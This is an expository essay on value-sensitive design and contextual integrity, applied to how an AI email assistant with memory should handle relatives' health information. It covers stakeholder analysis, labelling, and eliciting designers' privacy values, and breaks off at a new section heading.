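# Value-sensitive design and the specification of privacy preferences for AI systems

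## What value-sensitive design is and what an AI system needs to be told about privacy

Value-sensitive design is a method in which designers study the human values a technology will affect, such as privacy or fairness, and use the findings to shape the technology while they are still building it. Batya Friedman of the University of Washington and her colleagues have developed the method since the 1990s, mostly for information technology, including web browsers, implanted heart devices and simulations for city planning. It is harder to apply to AI assistants that read a person's mail and write on that person's behalf, because developers don't write rules for most of what such an assistant does with private information. The assistant learns that behaviour in training. A team that wants it to respect privacy has to find out what people think about privacy and then put the findings into a form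 that can be used in training.

Friedman and Hendry (2019), in *Value Sensitive Design*, trace the method to a 1992 paper by Friedman and Peter Kahn on human agency and responsible computer systems. Friedman and Kahn ended that paper by calling for empirical study of people's moral psychology to be added to the philosophical analysis. Friedman first used the method's name in a short magazine article in the mid-1990s. Several research communities, including computer ethics and participatory design, already worked on computing and values, but by Friedman and Hendry's account none of them directly addressed the engineering question of how to design for values once computers were everywhere. The US National Science Foundation funded workshops in 1999 and 2000 to set an agenda. The five people at the first workshop included Helen Nissenbaum, whose theory of privacy now supplies much of the vocabulary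 for research on AI assistants.

A survey from 2017 described 14 value-sensitive design methods, and the developers' own page, *About VSD*, now lists 22. Engineers still object that they trained as technical people, not moral philosophers, and ask how they should know what is right or wrong. Friedman repeats this objection in Tech Policy Lab's *Podcast explores value sensitive design with its creators* (2026). Much of the method is a way for engineers to avoid having to answer that question alone.

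### Values, and whose they are

The definition of a value in value-sensitive design has shifted slightly. The 2006 chapter *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning) defines a value as anything that a person or group considers important in life, with examples ranging from friendship and good science to morning tea. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) keeps "what is important to people in their lives" but emphasizes ethics and morality, which probably excludes morning tea. Privacy counts as a value under both definitions.

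Some moral philosophers find the definition too thin, while researchers who work with particular cultures and communities suspect that it assumes more universal agreement than exists. Friedman and Hendry call both complaints understandable and leave the content to each project, so one team may draw on care ethics and another on Buddhist principles. A team working on privacy therefore has to investigate which disclosures are wrong, because the method does not specify them.

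Value-sensitive design uses three kinds of investigation and moves back and forth between them. In a conceptual investigation, designers work out what a value means, whom the system affects and which values may conflict. In an empirical investigation, they use interviews, surveys, experiments or observation to find out what those people value and how they act, including any gap between what they say and what they do. In a technical investigation, they examine how existing technology favours some values over others, or build something new to support a value. For example, a blurred video link between offices favours the privacy of the person in the room, while a sharp one favours the group's awareness of who is in. A new design might be a notification service in which one person's wish for privacy overrides the others' wish to know.

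Value-sensitive design considers both direct stakeholders, who use the system or its output, and indirect stakeholders, who never use it but are still affected by it. Friedman and colleagues give the cautionary example of computerised medical records, whose designers considered the hospitals, insurers, doctors and nurses who would work with the records but gave too little thought to the patients described in them.

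Value-sensitive design also distinguishes between the designers' own values, the values that the project openly commits to supporting, and the values of the various stakeholders. UrbanSim, a large simulation that forecasts how a city will develop under different transport and land-use policies, shows why this distinction is useful. Friedman and colleagues report in the 2017 survey that its builders leaned towards environmental protection. But the project had committed to treating environmental values and others, such as economic development, even-handedly. The team therefore scheduled periodic design reviews to check that they were following the project's values rather than their own.

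The commitment made the simulation more technically demanding. Some residents cared a great deal about walkable neighbourhoods, and modelling walking requires a finer spatial grid than modelling only cars. A coarse grid would have looked like a neutral way to simplify the model, but it would have favoured drivers.

### The browser-cookie project

An early trial of the method concerned web privacy. Cookies, which are small pieces of data that websites store in a visitor's browser, make personalised pages possible but also let companies follow people from site to site. According to figures cited in Friedman and colleagues' 2006 chapter, 59% of the websites that collected identifying information in 2000 neither told users nor asked for their consent, while 88% of users wanted to be asked. Friedman, the computer scientist Edward Felten and others investigated whether a browser could support informed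 consent.

They began with the concept. Drawing among other things on the Belmont Report, an American statement of ethical principles for research on human subjects, they split informed consent into five criteria:

- **Disclosure:** the person receives accurate information about the benefits and harms to expect.
- **Comprehension:** the person interprets that information correctly.
- **Voluntariness:** nobody controls or coerces the choice.
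- **Competence:** the person has the mental, emotional and physical capacities that consent requires.
- **Agreement:** the person has a clear opportunity to accept or decline, and can withdraw later.

The team then audited the two leading browsers, Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, against the five criteria at each stage of their development over five years, starting in 1995. Cookies had become more visible, and users had more options for refusing them, but the browsers still gave no information about the harms or benefits of accepting a particular cookie. Internet Explorer users who wanted no third-party cookies, those set by someone other than the site they were visiting, had to decline them one at a time. Both browsers could alert a user when a site tried to store a cookie, but not when a site tried to use one. The default setting in 1999, as in 1995, was to accept all cookies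 without notifying the user. Millett, Friedman and Felten describe six such problems and propose remedies in *Cookies and web browser design*.

The team then rebuilt part of Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape, to add a sidebar that listed each new cookie, in red if it came from a third party and in green otherwise. Users could ignore the sidebar, or click on an entry to learn about that cookie and manage it there.

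Tests with users during this work showed that a browser could satisfy all five criteria and still fail by asking too often. People who are repeatedly asked about trivial cookies grow numb and give an important one no more thought than the rest. If the interruptions get bad enough, they stop reading and accept or decline automatically. In response to this empirical finding, the team revised the concept it had started with by adding a sixth criterion, minimal distraction.

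Friedman and Hendry explain that they deliberately chose "proof-of-concept" projects so that sceptics would have to argue against a working artefact. The browser does show that consent can be designed into mainstream software. It does not show that the method beats others, and ordinary usability testing might well have found the distraction problem too. The conceptual work seems to have been useful in the audit, because the criteria identify an accept-everything default as a failure of both disclosure and agreement, when it would otherwise look like a convenience.

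### An assistant with a mailbox, a calendar and a memory

Suppose an AI assistant can read a user's email and calendar, keeps memories (notes from earlier conversations), and writes messages on the user's behalf. The user once asked it about the side effects of chemotherapy, and the calendar shows a clinic appointment every third Thursday. A colleague writes to propose a meeting on one of those Thursdays. The assistant has to decline, and it has the information to explain why. The mailbox also contains a message from the user's sister about her divorce, and next week the user will ask the assistant to request a day off to help her move out.

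The user and the colleague who reads the reply are direct stakeholders. The sister is an indirect stakeholder. She wrote to a relative and has never agreed to anything an assistant might do with her letter.

In *Beyond Disclosure*, KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) discuss nearly the same situation, in which health details that a user gave while looking for advice resurface when the assistant drafts an email to a colleague. They point out that this can happen even if nothing went wrong when the system collected the information. The user may have volunteered it, and may even have switched the memory on. But many users will not have chosen which particular memories the system keeps. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users, which found that the system had created 96% of the entries without being asked and that 35% of the users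 had health information stored. With so few users, the 35% figure could easily change in a different sample, but the 96% figure is harder to attribute to the sample's size.

The reply to the colleague can go wrong in several ways, which *PrivacyFlow* (2026) sorts by mechanism. The assistant may state the protected fact, or give more detail than the task requires ("I have chemotherapy that morning"). It may put a harmless-looking reason where too many people can see it, such as the description of a shared calendar event. Or it may leave the fact out but give enough context for the recipient to work it out, for example by saying that the user is unavailable every third Thursday until June and would rather not share a room with anyone who has a cold.

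The last of these can cause harm even if no one reads a secret. In a hypothetical case from KC and colleagues, a cancer survivor has a legal right not to declare the old diagnosis to an insurer. A chatbot with memory helps to fill in the questionnaire. Its answers never mention cancer, but they mention regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break, and the insurer's software rates the applicant as a higher risk. A filter that searched outgoing text for the word "cancer" would not have blocked any of these answers.

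### Contextual integrity

A theory of privacy as secrecy handles these cases badly, since the user wants the assistant to pass on some information. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. A flow is appropriate when it fits the norms of its social context, such as healthcare, work, family or education. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes any such flow by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the terms on which the information passes, such as consent, confidentiality, a legal requirement or a sale.

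Bit by Bit's *Privacy* uses the standard example of a doctor sharing a patient's health record. Few patients mind if the doctor passes the record to another doctor, but most would object if the doctor sold it to a marketing company. The information, its subject and its sender are the same in both cases, but the sale violates the patient's privacy because the recipient and the terms have changed.

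Nissenbaum insists that a description is ambiguous if it leaves out one of the parameters, and cites two large surveys in which people judged short invented scenarios, or vignettes. Questions about an assistant can be ambiguous in the same way. "May it share your health information?" leaves out the recipient and the terms, so each respondent will assume different ones.

Five parameters may not be enough. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add a sixth, how the recipient uses the information, and in 2019 she was "increasingly persuaded". AI assistants are a good reason to add it. An assistant could stop proposing a user for a demanding project because it remembers their chemotherapy, without disclosing any forbidden fact to anyone.

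A harder problem is that norms may be missing. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, allow for three results when an analyst compares a flow with the norms. The flow may conform to them, it may breach one, or no norm may cover it. The last two results call for further evaluation of who gains and loses, of moral and political principles, and of the purposes of the context. Software that recalls a late-night conversation while writing to its user's manager is new enough that people may have no settled expectation about it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the relevant contexts and norms as hard to identify in advance, because an agent can act in many contexts at once, and reports that researchers disagree on whether to revise the theory, supplement it or replace it. For the assistant, the five parameters look safe enough for describing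 a flow, but whether a norm exists for each flow still has to be found out.

Distinguishing values, norms and preferences helps here. Privacy is a value because people consider it important, usually without a particular case in mind. A privacy norm is a shared expectation about who may pass what information to whom, and on what terms, such as the expectation that people won't spread a colleague's diagnosis around the office. Norms can be unwritten and can differ between cultures. A privacy preference is one person's judgement about a given situation. The user with the Thursday appointments may be happy for the whole office to know about them, in which case the assistant can share the information because it is the user's own. The same user may be just as relaxed about the sister's divorce, but that does little to settle whether the assistant may mention it, because that information is the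 sister's.

Privacy norms also don't always favor the person whom the information describes. Nissenbaum accepts that the purposes of healthcare can justify passing a patient's data to public health officials against the patient's wishes. She also grants that some entrenched norms may, as critics argue, reflect the preferences of the powerful. A specification that copied every existing norm could therefore build in those preferences.

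### How a learned system gets its aims

The Mozilla team could express its conclusions as features (a sidebar, a colour, a button) that anyone could look at and object to. A language model, the kind of system behind an AI assistant, has no comparable feature that could contain a rule about clinic appointments. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical settings until the model's outputs are roughly what its developers want, and the developers specify what they want by means other than visible features.

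One way to tell an AI system about privacy is through written instructions, which the model reads before it starts a task or developers use in training it. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of agents that operate a user's apps, gives an example. The agent must first work out who will receive its output, then which norms apply to that recipient, then which items on the user's screen are appropriate to share. In the sample norms, a thread with a manager is professional and minimal, while a family group is "informal but not a place for medical or financial detail". That is a reasonable guess, but it is wrong for many families. The instruction also forbids the agent to ask the user questions or show its reasoning, so a user whose family often discusses medical details would never learn that the rule existed.

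Developers can also supply labelled examples. People read draft replies and mark each one as acceptable, as a leak (it discloses something it should have withheld) or as an omission (it leaves out something the task needed), and the model learns to produce drafts like the acceptable ones. Alternatively, developers can use these judgements to train a reward model, which scores new drafts as the human judges probably would, and then train the assistant to score well. This lets them use a limited number of human judgements to train the assistant on millions of drafts that no human will read.

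Instructions, labels and rewards are all part of the specification, which is everything that defines what the system should aim at. Some privacy decisions remain ordinary features, such as which apps the assistant may open and whether it asks before it sends. Many others are now made through the data. Whether the colleague hears about the clinic depends on who wrote the practice scenarios, who labelled them, what the labelling guide said about health, and what the developers did when labellers disagreed. If two of three labellers accept "I have a medical appointment" and the third objects, a majority rule records the sentence as acceptable and discards the objection. Labellers will disagree in other cases too. *Say Something Else* (2026) notes that people often differ over what counts as a privacy violation, and concludes that fixed filtering rules are not enough on their own.

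Computer scientists used to avoid the problem. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) recounts that early formal work on contextual integrity took its norms from legislation and wrote them out in logic, which left the choice of norms to others. Later researchers have instead surveyed the public, using vignettes to measure what a population judges appropriate, including for chatbots. No statute covers the reply to the colleague in any detail, so asking the public is the only realistic option for the assistant.

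The task is to obtain a privacy specification from many people, including the sister, that doesn't just reflect the views of whoever builds the assistant. UrbanSim's designers knew which way they leaned, but an assistant's developer may not. A developer who doesn't discuss illness at work will see a mention of the clinic as a leak, while a more open one will find leaving it out needlessly cagey. Either may mistake this reaction for common sense and write it into the labelling guide. Asking more people helps only partly, because the builder still chooses the questions, the scenarios and the rule for combining the answers.

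## Defining privacy and identifying everyone affected

Before a team interviews anyone about the email assistant, it has to decide what to count as privacy, whom to treat as affected and which harms to look for. The team can use interviews and surveys to correct these decisions later, but only if the questions let respondents challenge them.

This work is the conceptual investigation, which Friedman and colleagues break into steps. The team starts from a value, a technology or a setting, then lists the direct and indirect stakeholders and the benefits and harms for each group. It then matches each benefit or harm to a value, defines the main values, and looks for conflicts between them. Definitions come late because a team often can't tell which values matter until it has identified the harms. A team that already knows it is working on privacy should probably draft a definition first, since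 the definition affects which harms it will notice. It should also expect to revise the draft, as the cookie team revised its criteria for informed consent.

*Repacking 'Privacy' for a Networked World* reports that about 72% of the privacy-related papers in its sample treated privacy as a general concern without saying what they meant by it. Developers who do have a definition may not have the same one as their colleagues. In *Lost in translation?*, a study of people who develop AI systems for assisted living, some used "privacy" to mean data security, others meant that the system should not intrude on or identify the person at home, and others connected it with interface design. Two engineers working on the assistant could therefore agree to "protect privacy", and then one might encrypt the mailbox while the other rewrites the drafts.

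### Three definitions and one message

Suppose the user's father has emailed the user and the user's sister to say he has Huntington's disease, which gradually damages movement, thinking and judgement. Each child of a parent with the disease has a one-in-two chance of inheriting it. The user asks the assistant to write to the user's manager requesting Friday off to take the father to a neurologist. The draft could mention a family appointment, say that the user's father is ill, or name the disease.

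Friedman and colleagues, in their table of values for designers, define privacy as a person's claim, entitlement or right "to determine what information about himself or herself can be communicated to others". Under this definition, the assistant should mention the father's illness only if he has agreed. His email didn't mention the manager, so the assistant should write only "a family appointment" in the draft. Someone labelling drafts would need to know only whether the father gave permission.

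But the diagnosis is also information about the user and the sister, who may both have inherited the disease. Three people have a claim over it, and the definition gives no way to rank their claims. It also classes a lot of ordinary behaviour as a privacy violation. People tell their managers that a parent is ill without asking the parent, and few of us would object.

Contextual integrity gives a different target because it judges a flow of information by the norms of its context. The user is the sender, the manager is the recipient, the father is the subject, the information is medical, and the terms are presumably that the manager will use it to decide about leave and keep it confidential. In most offices, "my father is ill" would probably be acceptable on those terms. Naming the disease is more doubtful, and copying in the whole team would change the recipients and might change whether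 the message is acceptable. The father's permission matters only to the extent that the norm requires it. Labellers would have to judge whether the message is acceptable in that kind of workplace, so they would need to know such workplaces. The method is weakest in identifying the subject, because an analyst who writes "father" there can easily miss the sister, even though any reader who knows how Huntington's disease is inherited can work out her risk from the same sentence.

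Mulligan, Koopman and Doty (2016), in *Privacy is an essentially contested concept*, reject the search for a single definition. They argue that people will go on disputing what privacy means, and that this is useful, because it allows the concept to change along with technology and society. Instead they propose to analyse each use of the concept in its own context. Their framework has five dimensions, which *Broadening Privacy and Surveillance* (2024) summarises as questions. For the message to the manager, a team might answer them like this:

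| Dimension | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Why does privacy matter here? | The father can choose who treats him as a sick man; the sister can avoid judgements based on a risk she may not have tested |
| Protection | Who and what does it protect? | The father's diagnosis, and both children's genetic risk |
| Harm | Which actions violate it, and whose? | The assistant names the disease; the manager repeats it, or quietly passes the user over for promotion |
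| Provision | What protects it? | Training, a request for approval before sending, the employer's confidentiality rules, the law |
| Scope | How broadly does it apply? | To anyone who later reads the message, including after the father's death |

One of the resulting requirements might be that a draft must not let its reader infer a relative's genetic risk unless the user has specifically asked for that. A simple rule about the father's consent would not have produced this requirement. But the framework takes longer to apply, and the designers still have to supply the answers.

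Wong, Mulligan and colleagues (2017), in *Eliciting Values Reflections by Engaging Privacy Futures Using Design Workbooks*, describe how designers used the framework on imagined sensing products. One was an implanted chip that lets parents follow a child's location. The designers reimagined it as a way for employers to track staff around the clock, as an intimate tool for two people and as a platform for advertisers. The chip hardly changes between these uses, but the people who need protection and the people who might violate their privacy do. A similar change would occur if the user moved the assistant from a personal account to a company account whose logs the employer can read.

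Scholars dispute whether privacy is an essentially contested concept. On a rival view, the things people call privacy share no single feature and only resemble one another, like members of a family. O'Hara (2018) finds good reasons for the rival view, but argues that it explains only why people agree about privacy, not why they disagree. A design team can leave this dispute open, but it has to write down the answer it has adopted, whether people disagree about what privacy is or about when it matters.

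The breadth of the definition has more practical consequences. Angel and Calo (2024), in *Distinguishing Privacy Law*, complain that privacy law has become the study of whatever courts and scholars discuss as privacy, and has spread to consumer manipulation and algorithmic bias. Solove (2026), whose taxonomy of privacy problems contributed to this expansion, answers that an inclusive and evolving approach is better than a search for privacy's essence, and that the choice can determine whether people get any protection at all. For example, an assistant might stop suggesting a user for demanding projects because it remembers their chemotherapy. Under a narrow definition, this is discrimination and not the responsibility of whoever handles privacy, but a small company may have nobody else to deal with it. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) starts from the harms that privacy prevents, which avoids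 having to decide which data are private.

Contextual integrity is probably the best working definition for the assistant, because labellers can apply it to a draft. The questions about protection and harm are worth adding because they bring in people like the sister. Control still seems right as a default for information that concerns only the user.

### Listing stakeholders, benefits and harms

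Value-sensitive design defines stakeholders by role, and one person can have several roles. *Methods*, a teaching text from the University of Washington, gives the example of a doctor who uses a health-records system, then falls ill and becomes a patient whose data the system holds. In our case, the manager may also have an assistant, which summarises the user's message and stores the summary. *Methods* also describes two common kinds of indirect stakeholder: bystanders, who come across a technology unexpectedly, and data subjects, about whom someone collects data. The father and sister are data subjects.

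A first table for the assistant might look like this:

| Stakeholder | Type | Possible benefits | Possible harms | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Direct | Saves time; avoids writing a painful message | The manager learns more than the user intended | Autonomy, privacy, trust |
| Recipient, such as the manager | Direct | Gets a clear reason and can plan cover | Gets a reply too vague to act on, or a secret to keep | Trust, courtesy |
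| People mentioned in messages, such as the father and sister | Indirect | Others offer help and make allowances | Exposure, pity, lost work or insurance | Privacy, welfare, freedom from bias |
| People who write to the user | Indirect | Get faster replies | Software reuses letters meant for one reader | Informed consent, trust |
| People who cannot speak for themselves, such as a young child or a parent with dementia | Indirect | Relatives arrange care more easily | Disclosures they can neither notice nor contest | Privacy, identity, welfare |
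| The firm that deploys the assistant | Direct | Revenue and reputation | Lawsuits, lost customers | Ownership, accountability |

Solove's taxonomy can help fill in the harms column. *User Privacy Harms and Risks in Conversational AI* (2024) applies it to chatbots, and several of its categories apply to the father. Secondary use occurs when the assistant uses a letter he wrote to his children for a request to an employer. Aggregation could reveal the diagnosis even if he had never named it, because the mailbox also contains clinic appointments and a pharmacy receipt. Exclusion applies because nobody tells him about any of this.

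Friedman and colleagues ask teams to take particular care with children and with elderly people whose cognitive abilities are limited. Members of these groups should represent their own interests in the design process, or advocates should do so if that is impossible. This is difficult with Huntington's disease, because the father can speak for himself today but may lose that ability while his email is still in the mailbox. The user is his most obvious advocate, but has a conflicting interest in getting the day off. A patients' organisation would be a safer choice during design, although it can't check each message.

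Friedman and colleagues also warn about personas, the invented individuals that designers often use to represent groups of users. A persona needs a coherent set of attributes, which makes it easy to produce a stereotype, such as a frail father who wants to keep everything private. They let one persona belong to several stakeholder groups, whereas the usual practice is one persona per group.

A leaked diagnosis is plainly a matter of privacy, but matching other harms to values takes interpretation. A vague reply to the manager might damage trust, or it might just be inconvenient. The table makes conflicts between values easier to see. The father's privacy conflicts with the user's freedom to talk about their own life, and with the manager's wish for a proper explanation. Friedman and colleagues advise treating most conflicts as constraints on the design rather than as choices between two values.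 The message "I need Friday off for a family medical appointment" satisfies nearly everyone here. That wording isn't enough if the company grants leave only for the care of a seriously ill parent. The assistant might then suggest sending the details to the personnel department.

Some evidence suggests that listing harms early is worthwhile. Janet Davis (2009) compared two workplace tools for sharing knowledge. BlueReach's designers assumed that people would answer questions to improve their reputations. CodeCOOP's designers used value-sensitive design and also considered how people might lose reputation, for example by asking a silly question. They dealt with this problem before building the system, and its deployment apparently succeeded. BlueReach's designers discovered the problem only after a disappointing launch. Comparing two projects in different organisations can't establish that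 the method made the difference, but designers would probably identify this harm by making a stakeholder table.

### Whom to put first

The table could be much longer. Friedman and colleagues accept that for some designs one could probably call everyone an indirect stakeholder. Their rule of thumb is to prioritize indirect stakeholders whom the system affects strongly, and large groups whom it affects somewhat.

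The father and sister qualify because exposure could seriously harm them. People who write to users qualify because they probably outnumber the users many times over, even if most of them lose only a little control over their letters. A friend who appears in the calendar as "lunch with Priya" doesn't qualify, unless the entry also includes why Priya is upset. The neurologist doesn't qualify either, but the assistant should still be careful with the neurologist's name, because the manager could learn something about the father from it.

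The rule leaves much to the team's judgment. Friedman and colleagues give no measure of "strongly" or "somewhat", and no way to compare severe harm to a few people with slight harm to many. The size of a group also depends on how the team describes it. Children of people with Huntington's disease are a small group, while people whose relatives mention their health in an email are a very large one. The rule covers only indirect stakeholders, so it can't settle how much the sister should count against the user, or against the firm that pays the people doing the analysis. *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021) lists "accounting for power" and "framing and prioritizing values" among the problems that still need sustained work.

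Noëmi Manders-Huits and Fahri Yetim, in separate papers from 2011, argued that value-sensitive design lacks a systematic way to identify stakeholders. Yetim recommended a set of questions about the sources of a project's motivation, power, knowledge and legitimacy, which the team answers twice, once for how things are and once for how they ought to be. If the firm alone decides what counts as a good draft, but the team thinks that people mentioned in the mail ought to have a say, the team has found stakeholders missing from its process.

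*Methods* has students cut a long list of stakeholders down to a few and give principled reasons for each choice. Giving reasons lets other people dispute a choice, though it doesn't make the choice correct. For example, someone could check the claim "We left out friends in calendar entries because the entries rarely reveal anything" against real calendars.

### Whether to start from a list of values

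In *Values as lived experience*, Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche (2009) object to starting with values that researchers have already named. They argue that Friedman and Kahn's earlier list of 12 values "with ethical import" puts what researchers in human-computer interaction already study ahead of what stakeholders care about, which may be quite different. A researcher who arrives with privacy, trust and autonomy in mind will tend to hear about those values. If the father mainly worries that his children will fall out over who looks after him, the researcher may classify this as "welfare" or miss it.

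They suggest letting values emerge from fieldwork instead, and recommend the photo elicitation interview, in which participants talk about photographs, typically ones they have taken. This gives participants more control over the direction of the interview. In a study for the assistant, someone might photograph a hospital letter on the kitchen table, or a phone face down at dinner, and explain who may look at it, without the interviewer having to mention privacy.

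Pommeranz and colleagues (2011) later compared these interviews with a standard questionnaire about values and with a task in which participants tagged photographs. The interviews produced more descriptive accounts, tied more closely to particular situations, but they didn't show how people's values inform their behaviour, decisions or trade-offs. This gap is serious for an AI system because labelling a draft involves making a decision. The photographs could help a team write realistic scenarios, but other people would then have to judge drafts based on those scenarios.

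Lists can be defended on the grounds that designers should treat them only as prompts. Friedman and colleagues call their own table "definitely not intended as a complete list" and mention loyalty, kindness and diplomacy among the values it omits, all of which seem relevant to writing about a sick father. Borning and Muller (2012), in *Next steps for value sensitive design*, accept that a list can help, especially when there is no time for fieldwork, and may stop designers from overlooking something. But they want each list to come with its context, including who drew it up, in this case a group of Western, upper-middle-class academics.

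The objection is fairly strong in the assistant's case, because the team chose privacy as its subject before asking anyone. The team could easily hold a few open interviews about family email before settling the definition, and use the list afterwards to check for gaps.

### Whether any values are universal

Friedman and colleagues also claim, based on psychological and anthropological evidence, that people everywhere share some, but not all, values, though the forms these take vary by culture and period. They present this as an empirical claim. Their example is that Inuit people living in an igloo have conventions that secure some privacy, even without the separate rooms that provide it in most Western homes. A value looks more universal the more abstractly a researcher describes it, while describing particular acts shows more variation.

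Borning and Muller think the method overclaims when it treats some values as universal, and that this has discouraged people from using it. Alan Borning had co-written the 2006 chapter that made the claim. He and Muller worry that people who believe in universal values may come to believe that one group is the keeper of those values and may impose them on others. They would prefer value-sensitive design to take no position on whether values are universal, and let each project adopt and defend its own position. Martin, Clancy and colleagues (2023) argue in *Why do we Need Norm Sensitive Design?* that the values the method promotes reflect Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies and do not represent the world's population. David Saab (2008) had already described privacy and autonomy as values of individualist cultures and group cohesion as a value of collectivist ones,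 though he noted that this model needed more empirical support.

The distinction between abstract values and local forms answers part of this criticism. Two societies can disagree about who may hear a diagnosis and still both have some form of privacy. But this claim is hard to refute because it is so general, and a developer who knows only that everyone values privacy in some form still doesn't know what to write to the manager.

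Training data consist of particular acts, and Friedman and colleagues expect the most variation at that level. One family may leave it to the father to announce his diagnosis, while relatives in another may regard it as the whole family's business and be hurt if the assistant keeps it from an uncle. Even if people in thirty countries share an abstract value of privacy, a firm that collects labels in one of those countries and sells the assistant in all of them would need evidence that the labels fit the other twenty-nine.

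## Drawing out the privacy values of product designers

The people who build the email assistant have their own opinions about privacy, which will affect the product whether or not anyone asks about them. Shilton (2013), in *Finding Values Levers*, notes that designers make value choices that influence how a technology is used, sometimes without realising it. An engineer who decides how long the assistant keeps its drafts, or whether it may search old mail for context, is making a choice about privacy. One reason to interview designers is to find these choices while they are still easy to change.

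Another reason to draw out designers' values is that designers know where the data goes. Katie Shilton, who studies ethics on engineering teams, worked from 2007 to 2010 with a laboratory that built phone software for collecting data about people's daily lives. The laboratory held focus groups with Los Angeles cyclists about an app that would plan and record their routes, which would document where they lived and worked. Shilton and Anderson report in *Blended, not Bossy* that very few of the cyclists expressed concern about privacy, and some developers concluded that users didn't care. But the prototypes had shown the cyclists only the interface, without explaining how the laboratory would store the data or how easily someone could share, steal or sell it.

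Users of the assistant would be in a similar position, because they see only a draft and a send button. Its developers know whether the assistant copies the father's diagnosis from his email into its memory, and whether a draft that names the disease stays in a log after the user deletes the sentence. The team needs this knowledge before it can ask users sensible questions. But an engineer who knows where the log is can still be wrong about whether the sister would mind, so this knowledge doesn't make the developers' own preferences authoritative.

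### Stating the team's own position

The team should write down its own privacy values before asking anyone else about theirs. Shilton and Anderson cite Michael Muller's warning against an "undifferentiated mixture" of researchers' own values and the values they attribute to other people. For example, an interviewer who considers illness private might write "wanted to protect her father" about someone who said only that her manager gossips. If the team has already recorded its values, someone else can check whether they influenced the interview notes.

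Shilton advised the engineers of Named Data Networking, a project to develop an alternative to the Internet's basic protocol. Before she started, she went through their publications and grant documents to identify the values they expressed. The documents often mentioned security and privacy but defined neither. She then divided privacy into parts such as anonymity, hiding information and forgetting, which are much easier to check against a design.

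A declaration can also be very short. In their guide to designing games, Mary Flanagan and Helen Nissenbaum acknowledge a bias towards values from liberal, egalitarian democracies, so readers elsewhere know what to be wary of. Wong and colleagues originally made their imagined products, including the tracking chip for children mentioned in the discussion of definitions, to examine their own thinking about privacy and surveillance, and only later showed them to other people.

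For the assistant, each team member could separately mark the same twenty drafts as acceptable, a leak or an omission, and give a reason each time. The team could then compare the answers, add what the firm stands to gain, and write a statement like this:

> Most of us would leave health information out of any message to a manager, but none of us has had to explain a long illness to an employer. We disagree about whether a user may mention a sister's divorce. The company earns more if users let the assistant read all their mail.

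The second and fourth sentences are probably the most useful to an outsider because they suggest why the team might hold the view stated in the first sentence. The marked drafts are also worth keeping as a record of what the team thought before it heard from anyone else.

A team can declare only the leanings it notices, and people rarely notice assumptions they share. Shilton and Anderson found that outsiders were more likely to ask about them. In a project on home blood tests, researchers interested in trust asked the engineers to discuss the app's scale for displaying vitamin levels. A stretched scale makes a small deviation look large, so the choice of scale could alarm or reassure people.

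Shilton and Anderson report drawbacks to using outside advisers, who tend to arrive with a fixed list of values and may become the team's only authority on ethics. In two of their projects, conducted mostly at a distance, building enough trust with the engineers took years. A small company could at least ask someone from another department to read the statement and say what is missing.

### Imaginary products as interview prompts

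A designer asked directly what privacy means may well give a textbook answer. Wong and colleagues instead showed people products that didn't exist and asked for their reactions. Their workbook contained 15 designs based on four technologies. Three of the technologies came from Dave Eggers's novel *The Circle*: a tiny camera that streams live video, a tracking chip, and a neighbourhood-watch system that shows unregistered people as red figures. The fourth was a real prototype that detects breathing and heartbeat through walls. The designs looked like ordinary app screens, Amazon pages and advertisements, and they didn't explain how the products would work.

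The researchers presented the designs in three formats: a glossy hardcover book, sketches on plain paper, and cards that people could spread out on a table. They expected the sketches to attract more criticism than a finished-looking book, and the cards to make comparison easier. The book contained so much text that they dropped it after one interview. Six people saw the sketches and three saw the cards, which is too few to show which format works best, but the researchers weren't trying to measure that.

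The ten participants were graduate students, nine of them from an information management programme in the San Francisco Bay Area that trains people for technology jobs. Most had already worked in the industry. Each spent about an hour looking through all the designs and thinking aloud. The interviewers explained that they had no plans to build the products, but they didn't say that the designs were about privacy. They occasionally asked how comfortable the participant felt with a design and what technical, legal or social changes might help.

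Privacy came up anyway. Wong and colleagues sorted the moments when participants discussed values into eight overlapping types:

- imagining themselves as users
- drawing on their professional experience
- treating the products as real
- reacting emotionally
- comparing the products with present technology, law and norms
- questioning the motives behind a product
- comparing different ways of building the same product
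- comparing one product with another

The first type produced a remark about the TruWork design, the employers' version of the tracking chip, which had the slogan "Is John really sick today?" A participant imagined being the employee and said that "it shouldn't actually matter if I'm really sick", because people have many reasons for not explaining an absence. This is an argument for the assistant leaving the clinic out of its reply about Thursday, even when the recipient would be sympathetic.

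Another participant imagined receiving data about her grandmother's heartbeat and mood. She could see a case for knowing that her grandmother's pulse was weakening, provided her grandmother agreed. But she thought it was her grandmother's "prerogative to tell me" whether she was happy. Both facts concern the same person's health and would go to the same relative, so a rule about "health data" would miss this distinction.

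A data scientist in the group compared two ways of building an airport system that flags suspicious people. He accepted flagging someone with a criminal record but objected to predicting who might commit a crime, and admitted that this was probably bad for people in his own job. Travellers would see the same red figure on the screen either way. A similar distinction for the assistant would be between repeating what the father wrote and working out the sister's risk from it.

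Wong and colleagues treat values as something people use to interpret a situation. They say they weren't trying to extract fixed values from participants, and they explicitly reject reading their findings as a list of design requirements. This seems sensible, because participants rarely accepted or rejected a product outright. Some wanted prominent notices wherever a product collected data in public, but also worried that people wouldn't see the notices or would have no real way to opt out. A requirement to "post a notice" would leave out those worries.

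The interviews also can't show how often designers think about privacy unprompted, because the researchers wrote provocative slogans to make participants more aware of it, and the students came from a programme that teaches the social side of technology. Still, a team could use the same technique on itself. It might mock up an advertisement for a "manager edition" of the assistant, which explains each employee's absences using the employee's own mailbox, and ask colleagues what is wrong with it. Some of their objections would probably also apply to the ordinary edition.

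### What designers raise while they are working

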